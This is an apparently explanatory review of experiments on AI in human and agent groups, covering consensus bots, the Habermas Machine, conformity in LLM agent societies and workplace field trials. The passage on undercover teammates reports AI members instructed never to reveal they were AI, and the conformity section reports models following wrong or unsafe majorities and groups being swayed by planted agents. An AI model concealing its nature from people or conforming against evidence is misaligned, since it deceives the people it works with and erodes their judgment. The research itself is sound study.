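Even a simple AI member can help a group. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported that simple bots with some randomness in their behaviour helped networks of people solve a colouring problem. In this problem, everyone picks a colour, and the group succeeds when nobody has the same colour as a neighbour.

Suppose four people stand in a line, and each must choose red or blue so that no neighbours match. They have chosen red, blue, blue and red, so the two in the middle clash. If the second person switches to red, she stops clashing with the third person but starts clashing with the first. The third person has the same problem, and the two at the ends have no reason to switch, so the group can stay stuck. If a bot in second place switched to red at random, it would clash with the first person instead, who has no other neighbour and could end the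 clash by switching to blue.

Mathematicians call this kind of trap a local optimum, because no single small change improves matters even though a better arrangement exists. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 2017 result to the bots' noise keeping groups from getting trapped. Too much noise would be harmful, since a bot that kept switching after the line was solved would create new clashes.

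Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, where players decide whether to give something up to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. These bots also used simple rules and information about only their own part of the network. The experiment measured people's willingness to cooperate, not the quality of their judgment.

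### Searching for a hidden word

Language models can contribute knowledge as well as noise. Li and colleagues tested what the models add to a search for ideas, using a game in which players guessed a hidden word such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, the player saw a score for how close its meaning was to that of the hidden word. The hidden word itself would have scored about 202.

Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new round began with the best guess so far as a hint. In the all-human groups, a different person played each round. In the AI-only groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In the mixed groups, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or Gemini and didn't tell people that some guesses might come from an AI.

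| Who played | Average best score per round | Share of guesses in a game that were different words |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |

The mixed groups scored highest, followed by the all-human groups and then the groups with only Gemini, so the mixed groups showed synergy. But the score averages the best guess from every round, which favors groups that get close early. The all-human groups had caught up by rounds nine and ten, so the AI saved time but didn't lead to better final answers than people could reach by themselves.

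People were more likely to abandon the hint and try something unrelated when it was poor, and they stayed closer to it when it was good. Gemini on its own stayed near the hint in 99% of rounds, however poor the hint was, according to another AI model that classified the guesses. In a mixed group, a person could move the search to a more promising area, and Gemini could then work through the words nearby.

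The scores fit this explanation. People did about as well in mixed groups as in all-human ones, while Gemini did much better with people than without them (by 0.62 standard deviations). Most of the mixed groups' lead over the all-human groups must therefore have come from the rounds that Gemini played with hints from people.

Giving half of Gemini's rounds to people raised the average score by 22.5 points, while giving half to GPT-5.1 raised it by 7.6. Adding GPT-5.1 didn't broaden the search, as the share of different words stayed at 37%. Making Gemini's guesses more random didn't help. A random switch has a good chance of helping in the colouring example because there are only two colours, but the word game accepted more than 660,000 words, so a random word would almost never be close. People contributed a better sense of when to give up on a hint.

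Unusual guesses also carried little risk in the game, because the score exposed a bad guess at once and only the best guess went on to the next player. The lung panel has no such score, and a group that can't tell which idea is best may gain little from having more ideas. Newer models may also search more widely than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in June 2025.

### Teammates that nobody knew were AI

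Players of the word game never talked to one another, but *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) put AI members into live text discussions without telling the human members. The study covered 905 people in 572 groups of three, which had no, one or two AI members. Each group had one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness, discussing whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot.

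People did the task alone, discussed it with their group for ten minutes, then did it alone again. The difference between the two solo attempts shows what each person took from the discussion. A joint answer couldn't show this, because it might have come from one strong member.

The researchers instructed some AI members to be supportive, by encouraging others and looking for agreement. They instructed others to be contrarian, by questioning assumptions and challenging any consensus that began to form. Both kinds wrote casually, made occasional small mistakes and had instructions never to reveal that they were AI. About every 25 seconds, each had a 50% chance of posting a message.

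Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 31% of the AI members as AI, but also 28% of the humans, so their AI labels were hardly better than guesses.

The AI members still affected psychological safety and the quality of discussion. Psychological safety is people's sense that they can take risks and raise problems in a group without suffering for it. It was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups of two people and one contrarian AI than in all-human groups. Raters who didn't know which groups included an AI also scored the quality of these discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. One supportive AI raised the quality score by 0.59 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on psychological safety.

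The raters scored whole conversations, so part of the change in quality may come from the AI's own messages rather than from how people responded. The analysis also allowed the effects to differ between tasks, so these figures may describe only one of the three.

AI members generally made no difference to how much people improved between their two solo attempts, except on the survival task, where the researchers could compare people's rankings with an expert's. On that task, people who had talked with another person and one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and those who had talked with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. One supportive AI or two contrarian ones produced no reliable gain, so disagreement alone does not explain the gains well.

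The AI members may simply have had more information about survival. The exercise dates from 1987, so language models could have learned the expert's ranking, or the reasons for it, from their training data. Yan and colleagues didn't test the AI alone, so they can't tell whether the groups reasoned better or people picked up answers from a better-informed teammate. They also scored people individually, so it is unclear whether teammates' second rankings had more errors in common.

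The contrarian may have helped, but it also made the group's atmosphere worse, as the AI critic did in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. A company that wants both accuracy and openness might use a contrarian for factual questions and remove it when people need to admit mistakes.

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the conversations of 92 groups doing the survival task. People wrote about as much with an AI member as without one, and participated about as evenly. But groups with an AI more often connected the facts of the scenario to a sound principle. In one example, a contrarian AI objects that the lighter has no fluid, but also tells the group that steel wool and sparks will start a fire.

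This study probably does not independently confirm the larger experiment. Both papers report the same pilot test and the same number of people in the matching AI conditions, which suggests that they share data. The number of coded messages suggests that they included the AI's own, so the reasoning may have improved partly because the AI wrote some of it.

No participant in either study knew for certain that an AI was present. The larger study's main results held after Yan and colleagues accounted for how well people detected the AI, but suspecting that a teammate is an AI is different from being told so. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment described earlier, disclosure removed the bots' advantage, and it could also weaken the effects of a supportive or contrarian AI teammate.

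### How AI agents follow a majority

Developers increasingly build systems in which several AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, work together. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether such agents could agree on one of two equally good options. *Science Advances* has since published the research (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*).

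Each agent began with one of two opinions, chosen at random. At every step, a program picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others' opinions and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. Each agent had about ten turns. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Those running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

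A single formula described nearly all the models:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent picks option A, and m is A's lead over B, so m = 0.2 when 60% of agents support A and 40% support B. The tanh function keeps P between 0 and 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

If β is 1, an agent facing a 60–40 split in favor of A picks A about 60% of the time, so the split tends to persist. If β is 3, the agent picks A about 77% of the time and the majority grows. If β is below 1, the majority tends to shrink. Larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

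For most models, β eventually fell as the group grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the experiment included no people, and maintaining relationships is a different task from reading a list of votes.

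*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the limits: models have trouble reading long lists. In its tests, models could detect strong majorities at every group size, but narrow ones became harder to detect as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues report no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tests, so the cause is still disputed.

Following the majority makes sense when agreement is all that matters, such as when drivers choose a side of the road. It's riskier when there is a right answer, because copied votes add little evidence. Dolan reports that two follow-up preprints found signs of this risk, with models conforming to wrong answers and unsafe values.

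### How a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with opinions on which models already had leanings. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from pro- and anti-immigration to cats and dogs. The formula gained one term, h, for the agent's own leaning towards A:

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

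Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the other agents are evenly split, an agent picks A 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will probably settle on A. But if nearly everyone starts with B, the majority outweighs the leaning and the group settles at about 94% for B, where an agent asked again has only a 6% chance of picking A. If the leaning were stronger, at h = 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group would pick A 77% of the time, and a large majority for B would not last.

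The same thing happened with real models. Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept it. When 35 did, some groups kept it and others switched. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always came back to renewable energy. Groups could get stuck against their own leaning on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model.

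The researchers then added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Adding 35 to a group of 50 reversed its position on the gender question, and the reversal lasted after they were removed. Even 225 could not permanently change a group's position on renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents could change a group's position, and report that for some pairs fewer than 10% would be enough. Their main example is much less alarming, because the 35 added agents made up about 40% of the enlarged group.

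The "misalignment" in the title means that a group ends up somewhere other than where it would have settled from an even start. This need not be harmful or wrong, as one of the pairs was tea and coffee. Still, a developer who tests agents one at a time may fail to predict what a group of them will support, which bears on whose goals a group's AI system should serve.

### From simulated groups to mixed ones

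Using simulations, De Marzo and colleagues could run tests that would be impractical with people, such as starting a group from the same position 25 times or removing its most stubborn members halfway through. They found that a majority can persist even when most of its members would lean the other way in an evenly split group. Designers of groups that include both people and AI systems can check for this risk, especially if the AI members vote early and everyone can see the count.

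The simulations can't show how strong that risk is in a mixed group. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions. They had no arguments, evidence or memory of their own earlier views, so they had little to consider except the majority opinion. People bring reasons and private knowledge, and they may trust some members more than others. The AI members may also behave differently around people, as Gemini did in the word game.

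Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested AI-only groups on problems that had right answers. In one problem, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and debate preserved the error because they relied on the same reports. When a group using a small Llama model checked each report against the original record, it beat a much larger Llama model without the check by 68 percentage points. This check requires a reliable record.

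Another of Han's problems resembled a hidden profile, with 16 clues spread among several agents. Accuracy was 26% when three agents had two clues each, 96% when they had four each, and 100% when four agents covered all 16 clues between them. Once the clues were in a shared table, the agents generally used them correctly, whereas the people in Alsobay and colleagues' three-city experiment often didn't. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that a fix for AI groups may not work for people.

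Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups containing both people and AI agents. Over 40 rounds, participants in random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured how alike everyone's descriptions were at the end.

| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
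|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few AI agents seemed to help people agree, and the shared description remained a human one, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up 75% of the group, agreement was high again, but the group talked about triangles and squares. Comparisons with animals or familiar objects fell from 80% of expressions to 5%. At proportions in between, neither people nor agents adapted enough to settle on one way of describing the shape.

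The dip also depended on the model and its instructions. With a weaker model at the 33.3% level, similarity rose to 0.73. When the researchers told the original agents to keep their own wording, agreement fell further, but the agents' ideas had more influence on the result.

These findings are tentative. The reported statistics are consistent with a single group of 24 in each mixed condition, so one unusual group could explain a difference between conditions. The shape had no correct description, so similarity measures agreement rather than accuracy.

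If a lung panel had several AI members, the doctors would need to know whether a fact that contradicts the majority view could still change the decision. In De Marzo's simulations, the chest physician would be one name on a list, and the majority could outweigh her vote. In a real meeting, she could explain that the patient had worked with asbestos, and the AI members might then change their votes. But she might not mention it if she had already seen them all vote against a biopsy.

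## Experiments with AI systems that mediate disagreement

The lung panel's disputes have right answers, even if the doctors learn them late, but many groups have to settle questions that don't, such as whether to lower the voting age. Researchers have tested AI mediators, which draft statements or rephrase messages, mostly on political questions. Their experiments therefore measure agreement, fairness and courtesy, but not how often a group was right.

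### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind, where most of them work. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The study included 5,734 adults in the UK.

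The machine works like a go-between who sees each side in private. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule turns the predicted rankings into a winner. The system runs several such elections, and the members rank the winning drafts themselves.
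5. Each member privately criticises the draft that the group ranked highest.
6. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms and holds new elections. The members rank the results, then choose between the first statement and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other wins. If no draft does, the rule compares chains of victories. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the rule also ignores how strongly people feel, which leaves them less to gain from exaggerating. They add that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement.

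However, the rule does not protect a minority. If three members out of five share a favourite draft, it beats every other draft by at least three votes to two. The winning draft includes the minority's views only if some drafts include them and part of the majority likes those drafts.

### Agreement before and after

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In this part of the research, the groups did not critique the statements, so the comparison covers only first drafts.

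Members' criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply like a text more once they have worked on it, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which the machine used the members' criticisms for some statements and ignored them for others. Members ranked statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms.

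Group members also agreed with each other more after the discussions. Before and after, they rated their agreement with positions such as "Taxes are too high", and the researchers calculated the difference between the shares on the two sides. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points on this index, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person switching from the minority to the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

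In 75 comparison groups, reading and rating one another's opinions without seeing a group statement didn't change agreement. But people in these groups never talked to each other, so the result doesn't show that the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds that the human mediator won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

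The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. Language models can persuade people, so the researchers checked whether opinion had moved further when the machine's statements leaned to one side. They found no reliable link, though a check of this size could miss a small one.

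### Whether minority views survived

The researchers used a program that converts text into coordinates to measure how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. For each question, they drew a line from "yes, I agree" to "no, I disagree" and measured where each member's opinion and the group's statement fell on it. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism.

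This measure doesn't distinguish a statement that contains the minority's reasons from one that contains very little, since both may fall near the middle of the line. Suppose the majority's opinions sit at +1 and the minority's at −1. A statement at +0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. A statement that merely calls the question difficult might sit at 0, which would give the minority a weight of 0.5 even though it includes nothing the minority wrote.

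In a better test, the researchers asked 155 outsiders to rate statements by the machine and by the human mediators. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view. The article's abstract still lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The closest support for this is the outsiders' judgment that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The outsiders rated only first drafts, so their ratings can't show whether criticism brought the minority's reasons into the revised statements.

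### Rewording messages in an argument

A mediator can also change how people talk without proposing a joint position. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired them with people who disagreed with them about gun laws to discuss the subject in an online chat. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.

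The assistant stopped that person's first message longer than four words, then a message on every other turn, and offered three rewordings each time. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original. Argyle and colleagues report that writers accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions. Elsewhere they count 899 replaced messages, exactly half the number of accepted suggestions, so the acceptance rate needs checking.

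The reworded messages contained more acknowledgement, agreement and positive emotion than the originals but covered the same topics. People whose partners used the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and consider their views. The gain was about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions. Only 44% of people were in such chats, and the 6-point estimate assumes that the assistant didn't affect who stayed.

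The assistant's users did not rate their conversations any higher, though their reciprocity rose almost as much as their partners'. Opinions on gun laws changed little, and no more with the assistant than without it. This was what Argyle and colleagues wanted, since their aim was to improve the conversation without pushing anyone towards a view. They contacted people again nearly three months later and found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

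A person may feel understood after reading a sentence that GPT-3 wrote and the sender only clicked on, even if the sender doesn't understand their position. To measure understanding, researchers could ask each person to describe the other's position and have the other rate its accuracy. The assistant added no facts, so any benefit to group reasoning is indirect. People who feel respected may be more willing to share what they know.

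### Several statements instead of one

When people want incompatible things, no single statement can represent them all. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that selects a small set of statements, so that each sizeable group of like-minded people gets one that expresses its view. A language model writes the statements, whereas social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a fixed list of options.

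Suppose a council wants three statements to represent six residents' views on traffic in a shopping street. Each resident rates each of four possible statements from 0 to 6 for how well it captures her view.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it open to all traffic | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
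| Close it only at weekends | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| The street should work for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With six people and three statements, each statement has to represent two people. The method scores each statement for every pair of people by the lower of their two ratings, then picks the statement with the highest score. Closing the street comes first, because Ann and Ben both rate it 6. The method adds it to the set and removes Ann and Ben. Among the other four people, keeping the street open scores highest, because Cara and Dev both rate it at least 5. Weekend closure then represents Eve and Finn, who both rate it at least 4.

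The guarantee is a condition called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to n/k people, rounded up or down where necessary. The set of statements fails the condition if at least n/k people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their matched statements below it. Suppose the council replaced weekend closure with "The street should work for everyone" and matched it to Eve and Finn. The set would fail because both rate their matched statement 3 and weekend closure at least 4.

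Fish and colleagues proved that their method always meets this condition, even when compared with every possible statement. But the proof assumes a model that predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement for a group. In their tests on a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. The model also struggled to identify which people could agree, so the researchers grouped people in a separate clustering step and had the model write the statements.

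In August 2024, researchers collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy and produced five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five statements, 78 did. Most of the success therefore came from using a capable model and allowing five views.

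The researchers compared the two sets by looking for groups whose members all preferred the same statement from the other set. The largest such group had five members under their method and nine under the simpler one. A violation would have required a group of 20, so neither set failed this limited test.

### When a vague statement wins

The shopping street example also shows how a search for consensus can hide a dispute. "The street should work for everyone" is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the other statements by four votes to two, so the Schulze method would choose it. The residents would have an agreed text but still not know whether to let cars in. The Habermas Machine chooses from 16 drafts, one of which may contain a real compromise, but it selects for endorsement, and a vague draft is easy to endorse.

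Some critics reject consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, not because they share every view in it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that different instructions could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement.

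The experiments provide some evidence against the criticism that the machine's statements are bland. Outsiders found them more informative than the human mediators' statements, though they were also a fifth longer. Members of the citizens' assembly moved towards specific policies, such as reducing the prison population, so they did more than approve inoffensive wording.

The abortion pilot provides stronger evidence. On average, people rated the statement that represented them 5.31 out of 6, but the average across all ten statements in the two sets was only 2.74. A vague statement would have received similar ratings from almost everyone, so many of these statements must have taken a clear position. However, the statements oppose each other, so someone still has to decide what to do.

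None of these experiments shows that helping a group agree makes it more accurate. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does nothing to inform participants. If all five members of a group believe the same false figure, it may well appear in their statement. A mediator could make groups unanimous more often without making unanimous groups much more accurate, as Córdova and colleagues' facilitator did. Researchers could check this by testing a mediator on cases with known answers.

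A mediator could help the lung panel by passing facts between doctors. If the chest physician mentioned the asbestos in her private paragraph, the mediator could include it in a draft that her colleagues would read. But if the other four had already decided against a biopsy, the mediator might predict that they would prefer a draft that played down the asbestos.

### Summaries of public consultations

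Public bodies already use AI to process people's opinions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a study of 50 cases in 22 countries that the German foundation carried out with the OECD. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse consultation responses, though this is valuable only if the analysis represents the responses faithfully.

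*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) audited 18 models that summarised opinions on public questions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and asked 4,500 other people to give their own opinions and rate a summary. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score the summaries.

Researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on tariffs and by about 0.02 for one on how AI changes people's lives. When a program picked out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002.

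The random groups show that group size doesn't cause the gap, but they don't rule out a fault in the scoring model. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, and it might give unusual opinions low scores however well a summary covered them. Some omissions are also reasonable. For example, one unusual opinion came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 responses can probably leave that out. The audit didn't include summaries written by people, so it can't show whether officials would have treated minorities any better.

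A fair summary should also preserve people's reasons. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes mapping which arguments speakers used for and against each proposal, then checking whether the summary preserves those links, and tries this on European Parliament debates. Participants can also do some of the checking themselves. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a commentator's blog post, describes Dembrane, a tool that analyses small-group conversations while people are still in the room, so that they can correct its interpretation.

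Larger consultations also take more of people's time. In Camden, a London borough, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care as part of a trial of digital tools. Only 41 of them, selected at random to reflect the borough, went on to discuss it in three online sessions. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank running the trial, reports that seeing one another on video was important for building relationships. People using the Habermas Machine write privately and do not see one another.

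*Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save people time by having AI representatives deliberate for them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It gave language models a task that human groups had already discussed and found that the models agreed more often than the people had. The task was not political, and the models were not Habermolt's representatives. But if AI representatives behaved the same way, a council could treat a question as settled while its residents were still divided.

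## Field experiments in organisations

Most participants in the experiments so far were strangers whom researchers recruited online, paid a few dollars and never brought together again. In a field experiment, people do real work, often with colleagues, and the result may matter to their careers. They also know things about their jobs that researchers could not provide on an information sheet. But researchers lose some control, because staff miss meetings, leave early or ignore instructions. Field tasks, such as planning a new razor, also usually have no answer that can be marked correct, so researchers have to rely on experts' ratings or on market results such as clicks.

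### One person with AI and a pair without it

For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The 791 participants worked in research and development or on the commercial side. They developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and knew that the best proposals would go to their unit's leaders.

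The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one technical member. People with the tool also had an hour of training on it, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

| | One person | Pair | One person with AI | Pair with AI |
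|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Share rated in the top 10% of all proposals | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Rise in positive emotions, in standard deviations above one person without AI | 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that individuals with AI matched pairs without it. The individuals with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher. Even the low end of that interval puts them only slightly behind the pairs, which supports the conclusion.

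The gain for pairs is much less certain. AI raised their score by only 0.15, which could easily be chance (p = 0.242). AI may also have helped pairs as much as individuals, since the gains of 0.15 for pairs and 0.37 for individuals are not reliably different. The paper estimates from these figures that about 60% of the individual's gain came from AI doing what a teammate would otherwise do. It calls this split indicative, but even that is too strong, because the difference between the two gains may be noise.

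A pair also uses two people's time, so a fairer test would compare it with two people working separately. If 7.7% of people with AI produce a top proposal, the chance that at least one of two such people does so is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. Among pairs with AI, 15.0% produced one. Without AI, the figures are 11.3% for two people working separately and 9.5% for a pair. The paper suggests that AI and teamwork may be particularly powerful together for exceptional work, but two people with AI would have done about as well working separately, provided that someone could tell which of their proposals was better.

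The experiment had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show synergy. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI, so GPT-4 might have scored just as well unedited. The AI also made proposals much longer, at nearly 900 words for individuals compared with about 380 without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that experts didn't favour longer proposals among those written without AI, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to one more than twice the usual length.

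### Expertise, enthusiasm and choosing an idea

Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Among people who rarely developed products as part of their job, pairs without AI scored almost the same as individuals without it, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher. GPT-4 evidently provided useful knowledge about product development that an inexperienced colleague could not.

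The researchers also report that pairs without AI produced either mostly technical or mostly commercial proposals, perhaps because one member dominated, and that AI made the mix more even. The evidence for this is thin. On their measure of whether a distribution has two peaks, pairs without AI scored 0.564, only slightly above the 0.556 a flat distribution would score, and pairs with AI scored 0.482. An even mix also doesn't prove that the two colleagues shared what they knew, since a language model can add a paragraph on marketing to a chemist's proposal by itself.

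People who used AI became more enthusiastic, energetic and excited during the task. Their negative emotions, such as anxiety and frustration, fell by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to people working alone without AI. But participants had joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get the tool may have been disappointed. The experiment also lasted only a day, so it didn't measure how people would feel after months of working with a program instead of a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that less friction may not be good for creative work in the long run. The AI critic in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, which was useful but unpopular, is a reason to take this warning seriously.

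The most relevant result for group judgment is how well participants chose among their own ideas. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the one of their five that experts later rated best about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time. The ideas produced with AI were better on average, so the ones chosen were still better than those chosen by pairs without AI.

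Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised people's first ideas, or that people didn't understand ideas they hadn't developed themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither, and participants may not have asked the AI for help in choosing. The study's advance plan focused on quality and expertise, so this finding needs a separate test.

### A protocol for using AI together

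If teammates use AI separately, a company might tell them exactly how to use it together. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested such a protocol with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., working in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its part of the company. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

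Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to follow three steps:

1. Meet by video call.
2. Talk through the plan aloud while the software made a transcript.
3. Ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

The pairs with the protocol did much worse, scoring an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs. Of the 97 pairs with the protocol, 26 produced no document, compared with 4 of the 97 other pairs. Even so, they did not rate the experience significantly worse than the other pairs.

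The experiment can't show that the three steps caused the shortfall, because all the pairs without the protocol worked on one morning and all those with it worked on one afternoon. Farach and colleagues argue that afternoon tiredness usually has a much smaller effect than the shortfall, but they acknowledge that the network, the rooms or the organisers' energy could also have differed. They had not registered their plan in advance, and all of them work for Microsoft, though the result is unfavourable to the company's product.

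The grading is another reason for doubt, because a language model marked the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores. Pairs without the protocol averaged 740 words for the one-page plan, compared with 454 for pairs with it. Allowing for length reduces the gap in scores from 5.0 points to 3.3. In a smaller check, human graders ranked the plans in much the same order as the model, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

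Many pairs never carried out the protocol. Among pairs that produced a document and described how they had worked, the scores were as follows:

| How the pair worked | Pairs | Average score out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 84 | 17.2 |
| Protocol: met and used Copilot together | 22 | 12.5 |
| Protocol: met but used Copilot separately | 17 | 9.8 |
| Protocol: could not meet | 23 | 12.3 |

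Farach and colleagues take the spread among the last three groups as a sign that the protocol contributed to the low scores. But pairs that followed it scored almost the same as pairs that couldn't meet. Talking and drafting together can't have harmed pairs that did neither, so a more likely cause is the time they lost trying to connect, or something else about that afternoon. This comparison is also weak, because the groups selected themselves.

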